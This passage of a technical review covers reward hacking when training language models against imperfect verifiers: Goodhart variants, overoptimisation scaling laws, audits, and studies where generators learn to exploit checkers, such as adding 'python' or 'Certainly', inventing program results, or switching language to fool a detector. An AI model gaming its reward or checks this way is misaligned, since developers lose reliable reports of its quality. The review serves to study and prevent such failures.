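The panel's labels were often wrong by the oracle's standard. In a separate run of 100 rounds, AERO also had the oracle label every pair that the panel had labelled itself, and they agreed on only 76.4% of 6,381 pairs. In the main experiment with the smaller Llama model, the panel supplied about 99,700 labels and the oracle 81,800. If the same error rate held there, the oracle would have reversed the labels on about 13% of the generator's training pairs. Routing may still be worthwhile at that rate, since AERO's generators improved, but agreement within the panel is a weak guarantee that a label is correct.

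Shared errors make the problem worse, because they can push training in a consistent direction. In the example with four answers, a reviewer who sees only the contested ones corrects Answer 2 to 0.9 and Answer 3 to 0.2. The GRPO advantages become −0.09, 1.03, −1.59 and 0.65. This improves on the plain mean, because Answer 2 now gets the strongest reinforcement. But Answer 4 still has a positive advantage, because it wasn't contested and so the reviewer didn't see it.

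These reviews might still lower its score indirectly if the panel learns from them. If confident citations also appear in some contested answers and the reviewer marks those answers down, the verifiers may learn to discount citations everywhere, including in answers they used to agree on. This requires the shared error to appear in contested cases often enough for the verifiers to learn from it.

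### What acceptance cannot reveal, and what audits add

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers cannot, in general, find the errors a verifier accepts by watching training closely instead of using a reviewer. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each output. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones.

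The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, some accepted outputs are correct and the others are wrong. In the other, the correct and wrong outputs are reversed. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so every log of prompts, outputs, rewards and gradients is identical. A monitor that uses only these logs must make the same prediction about an accepted output in both worlds, so it will be wrong in one of them. A correction that makes errors rarer in one world makes correct outputs rarer in the other. A KL penalty has the same limitation, because it cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones. The result extends the earlier argument about shared errors in a panel's scores to the whole record of training. It does not apply to monitors with independent knowledge of the task that could rule out one of the worlds.

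An audit supplies such knowledge by revealing whether an accepted output is actually correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the direction of training. Let g be the direction in which a small change to the generator's parameters raises the acceptance rate fastest, and h the direction that does the same for the rate of accepted errors. The audits provide an estimate of h. Simply moving against h could also make correct outputs rarer, since both kinds of output depend on the same parameters. The method therefore first removes the part of h that affects acceptance:

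v = h − (g·h / g·g) · g

It then adds a step in the direction −v to the usual update. To a first approximation, this step leaves acceptance unchanged. Every accepted output is either correct or an error, so if the step makes errors rarer, it makes correct outputs more common by the same amount.

This was tested on a language model with 500 million parameters. The model had to turn six digits into twelve by a set of rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. Each run had 20 rounds and 320 outputs, and the table gives averages over five runs.

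| Training | Audits per run | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, auditing every accepted output | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of accepted outputs | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Without audits, the model learned to copy the hint almost every time. With 72 audits, a quarter of the number needed to audit everything, it learned to solve the task. A simpler version that moved directly against h reached similar final results (98.4% with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter of them). The extra step therefore mainly helped the model improve sooner.

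The task was unusually favourable to audits. The model had learned to produce correct solutions before this training began, the audits were always right, and at the start more than half of the accepted outputs were errors. If only 1% of accepted outputs had been errors, 72 audits would have had about a 49% chance of finding no errors.

### Auditing only splits, or some agreed cases too

Moya and colleagues randomly chose which accepted outputs to audit. Their estimate of h is correct on average only if every accepted output has a known, nonzero chance of being audited. Auditing only the outputs that verifiers disagree on breaks this condition, because it gives unanimous outputs no chance of being audited.

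Reviewing some unanimous cases leaves fewer reviews for split ones, where errors are more common. Kohli's nine judges made about 251 errors on 681 split items and 29 on 319 unanimous ones. At these rates, a developer with capacity for 300 reviews would find about 111 errors by reviewing only randomly chosen split items, or about 94 by reviewing 240 split items and 60 unanimous ones. The developer would find 17 fewer errors with the mixed sample, but would learn that roughly 9% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, with a margin of about seven percentage points.

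That information matters more once training begins. Suppose the generator learns to exploit a shared error until 40% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong. Reviews of split items would not directly show the change, and there might be fewer splits to review. The 60 random reviews of unanimous verdicts would find about 24 errors.

The reviewer has to find errors, and the corrections have to be large enough to make up for the copies that go unaudited. Suppose a reviewer audits a quarter of all agreed outputs, and an audit lowers Answer 4's reward from 0.8 to 0.3. The average reward over audited and unaudited copies is still 0.675. To compensate, developers can divide each correction by the probability of an audit. The correction of −0.5 becomes −2, so an audited copy receives −1.2 and the average over all copies is 0.3, the reviewer's value. Moya and colleagues use the same weighting to estimate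 h. This weighting adds noise, because identical outputs now receive either 0.8 or −1.2, and a lower audit rate makes the difference larger.

Neither AERO nor Moya and colleagues tested the two policies side by side. AERO's control showed that choosing contested prompts beats choosing all prompts at random, but not how a mixture would perform. Moya and colleagues used a single verifier, so there were no disagreements to select. The case for a mixture rests on the mathematics, which also gives the number of audits needed. A developer needs 59 random audits to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that affects 5% of agreed outputs, and 299 if the error affects 1%. A small programme of random audits will therefore tend to catch a shared error only after training has made it fairly common.

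## Why does optimising against an imperfect verifier eventually stop helping?

Audits can show that a generator has started to exploit a verifier's errors, but developers would also like to know in advance how far they can train against an imperfect verifier. That depends on the kind of error, because some errors only make the generator improve less than its scores suggest, while others eventually make it worse.

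### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that these often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a score is quality plus random error, because selecting high scores then also selects lucky errors. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed with averages of zero, and their variances are V and W. An output with score m then has an expected quality of

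m · V / (V + W)

If a reward model's errors vary as much as quality does, an output that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2. Half of the apparent improvement is luck, and the same effect underlies the best-of-K bound for panels. But a higher score still means higher expected quality, so this variant of Goodhart's law cannot explain why quality would fall. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, suggests that it is the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount. The two views are compatible because the discount corrects a developer's forecast of quality but does not identify which high-scoring outputs were lucky.

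Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs outside the range in which score and quality were related. This can happen because the verifier learned too simple a rule. For example, a reward model may keep rewarding extra length beyond the range it learned from, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation of the exploits they found. It can also happen because the relation itself changes at some point. For instance, a judge may assess code accurately up to its input limit and miss every bug after that. *Embedded Agency* treats this second variant as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

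Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Careful writers tend to cite sources, so a verifier may learn to reward citations. If a generator then adds citations to a careless answer, the answer scores higher without being any better. Answer 4 in the earlier example had this fault. Such an answer doesn't have to be extreme in any way, and its length and number of citations may be ordinary.

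Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a coding agent rewarded for every failing test it fixed could introduce bugs and then repair them.

### Is any imperfect proxy always safe?

Every practical verifier makes errors, but perhaps some proxies are imperfect in ways that can never do harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this idea a precise form. A proxy is hackable, relative to a set of possible generators, if the set contains generators A and B such that

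proxy(A) > proxy(B) and quality(A) < quality(B)

where both quantities are averages over a generator's outputs. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a generator with more proxy reward never lowers quality.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans three rooms, but a rubric works the same way. Suppose a good answer meets three equally important criteria and the verifier checks two of them. If each generator always writes one kind of answer, this proxy is unhackable, because an answer that meets more of the checked criteria can lose at most the one unchecked criterion. A verifier that checks only one criterion is hackable, because it scores an answer that meets only that criterion higher than an answer that meets the other two.

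Language models, however, are stochastic generators, which sample from many possible outputs. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all such generators are allowed, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is useless because it gives every generator the same average.

Ranking all individual answers correctly is not enough, as an invented example shows.

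| Answer | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Excellent | 1 | 1 |

The proxy ranks the three answers correctly, but optimising against it can still lower quality. A generator that writes the excellent answer 70% of the time and the poor one otherwise averages 0.7 on both proxy reward and quality. Switching to a generator that always writes the fair answer raises proxy reward to 0.9 but lowers quality to 0.5.

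The proof uses mixtures like this. The fair answer is worth a 50% chance of the excellent one when measured by quality, but a 90% chance when measured by the proxy. Any mixture that gives the excellent answer between 50% and 90% of the time is therefore better than the fair answer on quality and worse on the proxy. Such mixtures are ruled out only if each generator is worth the same percentage under both rewards, in which case both rank all generators identically.

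The theorem also holds if we consider only generators that are close to the best by the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. But for any finite list of generators that behave differently, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies this to two generators, the reference generator and the best generator under the repaired proxy. This guarantee is narrow, but it covers a comparison that developers care about, between a generator before and after training.

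The theorem shows only that a harmful switch exists. A particular training run may never make that switch, and the loss of quality may be tiny. The definition also counts harmless cases. A proxy is hackable if some brilliant behaviour earns little reward, even if the agent is very unlikely to find that behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition arguably too strict and say that developers have usually avoided reward hacking in practice. They conclude that developers should treat a learned reward as an aid to training and validate the resulting generator separately.

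### Fitted laws for the rise and fall of quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested when quality starts to fall, using the gold-model design that Coste and colleagues later adopted. A gold model with six billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the output it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a generator against each proxy, using either best-of-K or PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold model's scores.

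Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original one, and let R be the gain in the average gold score. The researchers found that these formulas fit their results:

best-of-K: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are positive, and their values depend on the method. a determines how fast quality rises at first, and b determines how strongly the curve bends downwards.

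The gain peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-K, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at log d = a/b − 1, where the gain is b·d.

For best-of-K with invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25. Best-of-K has a KL divergence of log K − (K − 1)/K, so developers would reach the peak with about 1,400 outputs per prompt.

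| Outputs per prompt | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sixteen outputs already give 79% of the largest possible gain. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when log d = 1.5, which corresponds to d = 4.48 and a KL divergence of about 20. The gain falls to zero when log d reaches 2.5, at a KL divergence of about 148.

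Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, without deriving them from a theory. But the best-of-K formula, which they chose using data for up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links the constants *a* and *b* to two of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. Proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to *d*, and the paper interprets the gap between its slope and *a* as regressional Goodhart. It attributes *b*, and therefore the eventual fall, mostly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxy models had smaller values of *b*, which fits the idea that they extrapolate better. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the same value of *a* worked for proxy models of every size.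 A larger generator gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

KL divergence measures how far a generator has moved. Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-K, both to improve the generator and to overoptimise it. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for another.

The gold model makes the experiment affordable, but its own mistakes count as correct, as they did in Coste and colleagues' experiments. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy chose "A sponge" from ten outputs, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it chose a muddled answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that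 errors in the labels also cause overoptimisation, which their experiment could not detect. They add that real settings may differ because the reward models in their experiment are correlated with one another. They also did not expect adversarial behaviour from the models of 2022, and warn that the laws may not hold once models are capable of it.

### Have the laws held up?

Later work supports the general shape of the curves better than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula fitted well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-K formula, fitted about as well, so the data don't distinguish between the two formulas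 for preference training.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They asked how the height of the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons that the proxy learns from. In their simplified theory, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with a standard deviation of s, and the gain is at most

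s · √( 2 · min( d², log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While the KL divergence d² is the smaller term, the bound rises in proportion to d, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Beyond that point, the data limit the gain, and moving the generator further cannot raise the bound.

The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer with the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed generator rather than training one, so their results don't test the reinforcement-learning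 formula.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* takes a different view of the early rise. This 2026 paper proves that the best possible reward gain under a KL penalty of strength τ is exactly

τ · [ KL(p‖p₀) + KL(p₀‖p) ]

where p is the optimised generator and p₀ the reference model, and it presents this as disproving the square-root relation. The result follows from the formula behind DPO, because the optimised generator's reward for an output is τ · log(p/p₀) plus a constant. But it does not exclude a square root. If rewards under p₀ are normally distributed with variance s², both divergences equal s²/(2τ²), and the gain is s²/τ, which is exactly s · √2 · d. The square root is therefore correct for normally distributed rewards and need not hold for others.

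None of these three works fits both of Gao and colleagues' formulas to a recent large model trained by reinforcement learning. The initial rise with diminishing returns is well supported, and the 2024 study found the decline in preference training too. The exact logarithmic form of the decline is much less certain, and developers should not use constants measured on one model to choose a stopping point for another.

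### Rare errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

A KL penalty keeps a generator close to outputs on which the verifier is fairly reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail if the verifier's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

Suppose the error has a heavy tail, so that under the original generator it exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The generator can then change so that a share 1/t of its outputs has errors above t. These outputs contribute at least 1 to the average proxy reward. The table compares the KL divergence this change requires with the divergence required for a light-tailed error, where the original probability is e^(−t).

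| Error above | New share of outputs | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the generator can get the same reward with a smaller and smaller KL penalty by producing rarer and more extreme errors. In the last row, 99.9% of its outputs are like those of the original generator, so average quality has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy-tailed error, proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks to zero and quality stays no higher than at the start. With the light tail, the penalty does not shrink, so it still discourages rare errors.

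They also prove that the quality of the best generator under the KL penalty can grow without limit as developers weaken that penalty. This happens when the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is also light-tailed but has no upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the error determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

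The catastrophic result shows that bad generators with low KL divergence exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will usually find them. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model. A search for unusual token sequences with high scores also found nothing worth exploiting, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The theorem does not apply directly to a verifier that scores outputs between 0 and 1, because its errors cannot be arbitrarily large, but such a verifier can still accept bad outputs.

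Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which optimisation fails even though the verifier is right on average at every level of quality and its errors are light-tailed. Quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The verifier's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on middling outputs, which are those within one unit of the average, and it makes no errors on the rest. Only about one output in 3.5 million has a quality above 5, but about one in 190 is a middling output with a score above 5. Nearly all the highest scores therefore go to middling outputs, and stricter selection never yields excellent ones.

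They suspect that such dependence explains the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments, since light-tailed independent errors would not cause a decline. Outputs with large errors may have features that people dislike, such as padding. They also allow that the older reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors instead.

### What limited optimisation can still achieve

Imperfect verifiers can still be useful. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), rewarding correct formatting alone produced about a third of the accuracy gain of exact answer checking. Developers can also stop well before quality falls. Under Gao and colleagues' formulas, stopping at half the peak distance, which is a quarter of the KL divergence, yields 75% of the largest gain for best-of-K and 85% for reinforcement learning, whatever the values of a and b. Going to twice the peak distance loses much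 more, with best-of-K losing the entire gain and reinforcement learning 39% of it.

A KL penalty may do little more than stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the starting model but not the gold score, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found a clearer benefit for Pythia models, where training with a KL constraint stayed stable at a learning rate that caused overoptimisation with an alternative that rewards varied outputs. With that alternative, a 2.8-billion-parameter model severely overoptimised at KL divergences that caused no immediate collapse in models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, so a fixed KL limit is not a reliable stopping rule.

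Developers cannot tell from the proxy reward when to stop training, because the reward is still rising when quality peaks. They need an outside measure of quality, such as the small labelled set that Shafayat and colleagues used to stop majority-vote training before it collapsed.

More data for the verifier justifies more optimisation, but the justified amount grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM), so doubling the number of comparisons adds 0.69 to the budget, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds 6.2.

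A verifier that extrapolates better can make a larger difference. In the best-of-K example, halving b to 0.1 doubles the peak gain to 2.5 and moves the peak to a KL divergence of 25. Best-of-K would need about 200 billion outputs per prompt to reach it. If the formula still held at that distance, developers choosing among a few hundred outputs per prompt would never see quality fall, but reinforcement learning could still take a generator past the peak.

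## Which verifier errors does a generator learn to exploit?

A verifier's error rate is a poor guide to which of its errors a generator will find. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the outcome of training depends mainly on whether the generator can trigger an error. Random errors mostly slow learning, but false positives that the generator can trigger may stall its progress or destroy abilities it already had. In the studies below, the verifier stays fixed during training and the generator cannot tamper with it.

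### How random errors weaken the training signal

Suppose a verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Let FP be the share of wrong answers it accepts and FN the share of correct answers it rejects. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − FN and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

J = 1 − FP − FN

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only this difference separates correct answers from wrong ones in training. J is 1 for a perfect verifier. When J is zero, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward on average, and when it is negative, training favours the wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, works out theoretically when such noise slows learning and when it reverses it. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, the theory predicts learning at a rate proportional to J when J is positive, and collapse when it is negative.

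The survey gives error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so its J is 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. A language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the comparison slightly. Suppose a quarter of the answers in a large group are correct. With a perfect verifier, the standard deviation is 0.433, and the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is 1/0.433 = 2.31. With the rule-based checker, which accepts 22.4% of the group, the gap is 2.15. With the language-model verifier, which accepts 46.2%, it is 1.01. If the language-model verifier's errors are random, it provides 44% of the perfect verifier's signal, and training should still move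 in the right direction.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested how much noise a generator can tolerate. They chose mathematics questions at random and reversed the reward for every answer to them, so that training favoured wrong answers on those questions. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B using PPO with no KL penalty. When they reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, FP and FN were both 0.4 and J was only 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. When they reversed the rewards for 50% of the questions, J was zero and training failed.

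This tolerance may not extend to other models. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning ability that Qwen acquired in pretraining. To test this, they rewarded Qwen for using 40 common reasoning phrases, without checking its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the outputs grew too long to give a final answer within the length limit. Most of the improvement on this benchmark therefore required no information about which answers were correct.

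Contamination may also play a part. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-focused relative of the model, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of the test, which suggests that the problems were in its training data. A model that only has to recover what it has already learned may tolerate noise that would prevent another model from learning.

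With a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, random errors can also lower final accuracy, not only delay it. In one study in the survey, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual outputs lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing those of up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2. This contradicts Lv and colleagues' argument that errors on individual outputs would barely matter. False positives also seem to be worse than false negatives at the same J. In code generation with a J of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when the errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

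### What one reachable error can do

To study systematic errors, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added them to an exact checker in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two base models for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered 20.6% of the test questions correctly and OLMo3-7B answered 16.2%.

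| Error added to the checker | Qwen accuracy after training | OLMo accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
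| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

J cannot explain the last row, where accuracy ended far below its starting point. The checker still accepts every correct answer, so FN is zero and J cannot fall below zero. If the errors were random, the worst outcome would therefore be no learning. J assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but here a wrong answer passes if it contains the right word, and training can make that word more common.

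When the word was "python", the generators began to write program code, which they could not run, and then made up the result, rather than just inserting the word into their usual solutions. When it was "Certainly", they put the word at the start of a mostly correct solution. Once nearly every output contained the word, nearly every output earned full reward, so the rewards gave the generators little to learn from. Accuracy stopped improving but did not collapse.

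Systematic false negatives did much less damage because the generator could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so it initially rejected almost every correct answer. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to write in a way the language detector misclassified. Both then improved at arithmetic after a delay. However, if a verifier rejects every answer on a topic, the generator cannot avoid the error and learns nothing about that topic.

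To explain why one word led to collapse and the other to a plateau, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to outputs containing the trigger. Suppose one of four answers is correct and has an advantage of 1.73, while each wrong answer has −0.58. A phrase that appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.58, while a phrase that appears only in wrong answers has −0.58.

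The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word trigger phrase. Four of these runs show how the phrase's initial frequency and conditional advantage combine.

| Outputs containing the phrase at the start | Conditional advantage | Final share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

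The first two phrases were about equally harmful, but only the more common one ruined the generator. The rarer phrase disappeared as the generator learned to solve the problems. Phrases that correlated with correct answers spread even if they were rare at first, and then training stalled.

An error is also harmless if the generator never triggers it. Egashira and colleagues trained a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and it never wrote "python", so training proceeded as if the verifier were perfect. A verifier that is safe to use with one generator can therefore do serious damage when used to train another.

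Reducing a verifier's error rate can make the outcome worse. When the verifier accepted answers close to the correct value on either side, training reached a plateau. When it accepted close answers only above or only below the correct value, it accepted fewer wrong answers, but the results were worse in both cases, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided error pushes the generator steadily towards answers that are too high or too low.

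### Predicting which error comes first

If reachability depends on both the generator and the verifier, developers should be able to estimate it before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, do this by multiplying two measurements. One is the generator's propensity, the share of its outputs that follow a given pattern. The other is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern as a correct answer. With N outputs per training step,

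exposure = N · propensity · false-positive rate

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of rewarded outputs with that pattern in a training step. It equals the number of outputs per step, N, times the pattern's share of those outputs, times the rate at which the judge accepts it. Suppose N is 256, and a judge accepts one pattern 90% of the time and another 61% of the time. If the first makes up 1% of the generator's outputs and the second 4%, their exposures are 2.3 and 6.2. The second should spread first, although the first would look more dangerous in an audit of the judge alone because the judge accepts it more often.

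The researchers tested this with seven language-model judges and 14 known kinds of degenerate answer, such as empty responses or bare claims to be correct. Their generator, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced these on its own (19 of 174,760 sampled responses), so they fine-tuned it on small amounts of each pattern (0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples). They rotated these amounts between runs so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

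The generator learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern that spread first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest propensity in only two. The researchers also ran six tests in which they added two patterns, one with the higher exposure and the other with either the higher false-positive rate or the higher propensity. They recorded their predictions before training, and the pattern with the higher exposure spread first in all six tests. Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin, since a pattern spread after the judge had rewarded it a few hundred times.

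A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether generators would exploit it. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on ordinary answers and another had 0.933, but generators exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted two of the degenerate patterns on more than 60% of problems. Such answers rarely appear in an ordinary test set, so accepting them barely affects measured accuracy.

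Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the generator later switched to a second pattern that the judge accepted more often. The method also covers only patterns the auditors have thought of. The evidence comes from one small generator that the researchers had deliberately taught to misbehave.

For a panel, the relevant false-positive rate is the rate at which the combined verdict accepts a pattern. Lyu and colleagues did not test panels, but suppose a pattern makes up 4% of 256 outputs, two judges each accept it on 60% of problems, and an output needs both votes. If the judges' errors are independent, both accept the pattern on 36% of problems, and its exposure falls from 6.1 with one judge to 3.7 with two. If they accept it on exactly the same problems, exposure stays at 6.1.

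### How learning spreads between prompts

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one question also changes its answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examines how this affects a verifier's errors by comparing training with a theoretical prediction. Under the formula behind DPO, two outputs with the same reward keep the ratio of their starting probabilities, so an accepted wrong answer that starts half as likely as the correct one stays half as likely. In theory, training therefore leaves the share of errors among accepted answers unchanged.

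Real training differs from this because the parameters are shared. The researchers used 64 multiplication problems and a tiny transformer with about 100,000 parameters, which let them calculate the probability of every possible answer exactly. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem, so its error rate was constant. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

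Before training, an average of 12.8% of each problem's accepted answers were wrong. After training, this share was 2.5% when every problem had a different accepted error and 16.0% when all 64 problems shared one. With GRPO on sampled outputs, the share fell by about 10 percentage points in the first case and rose by 66 in the second. When each problem had its own copy of the network, sharing an error made no difference.

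The direction follows from the advantages. Suppose the generator gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every prompt, and that a share u of the prompts accept it. Let V be the average pass rate. An accepted output has a reward of 1, so its reward minus the average is 1 − V. A rejected one has −V. The average push on the wrong answer is

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training therefore makes an error more common if it passes more often than the generator's average output, and less common if it passes less often. In a real network, the effect also depends on how strongly the prompts influence one another, which this simple version leaves out.

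Lyu and colleagues found a similar condition. Early in training, their vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of the generator's outputs on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. A pattern that passes 60% of the time therefore beats the average on hard problems but not on easy ones. All the exploitation in their main runs occurred on hard problems, although the hard and easy problems also came from different sources. GRPO adds to the difference because it gives an accepted output an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems, where most of the group fails, as on easy ones.

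The condition also fits a puzzling result from Egashira and colleagues. When their checker accepted "python" outputs only half the time, the generator did not exploit the error. Such outputs scored above average at first, when the generator solved about a fifth of the problems, but would have scored below average once it solved more than half. Getting better at solving the problems fast enough can therefore remove the incentive to exploit an error. That gives developers a reason to start with problems the generator can partly solve.

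Errors specific to one task should spread less, since the verifiers for other tasks reject them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of coding problems with incomplete tests, in which wrong programs inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The rate of rewarded wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps. Li and colleagues suggest that such errors are too task-specific to reinforce one another, but they have not tested this on a full-sized language model.

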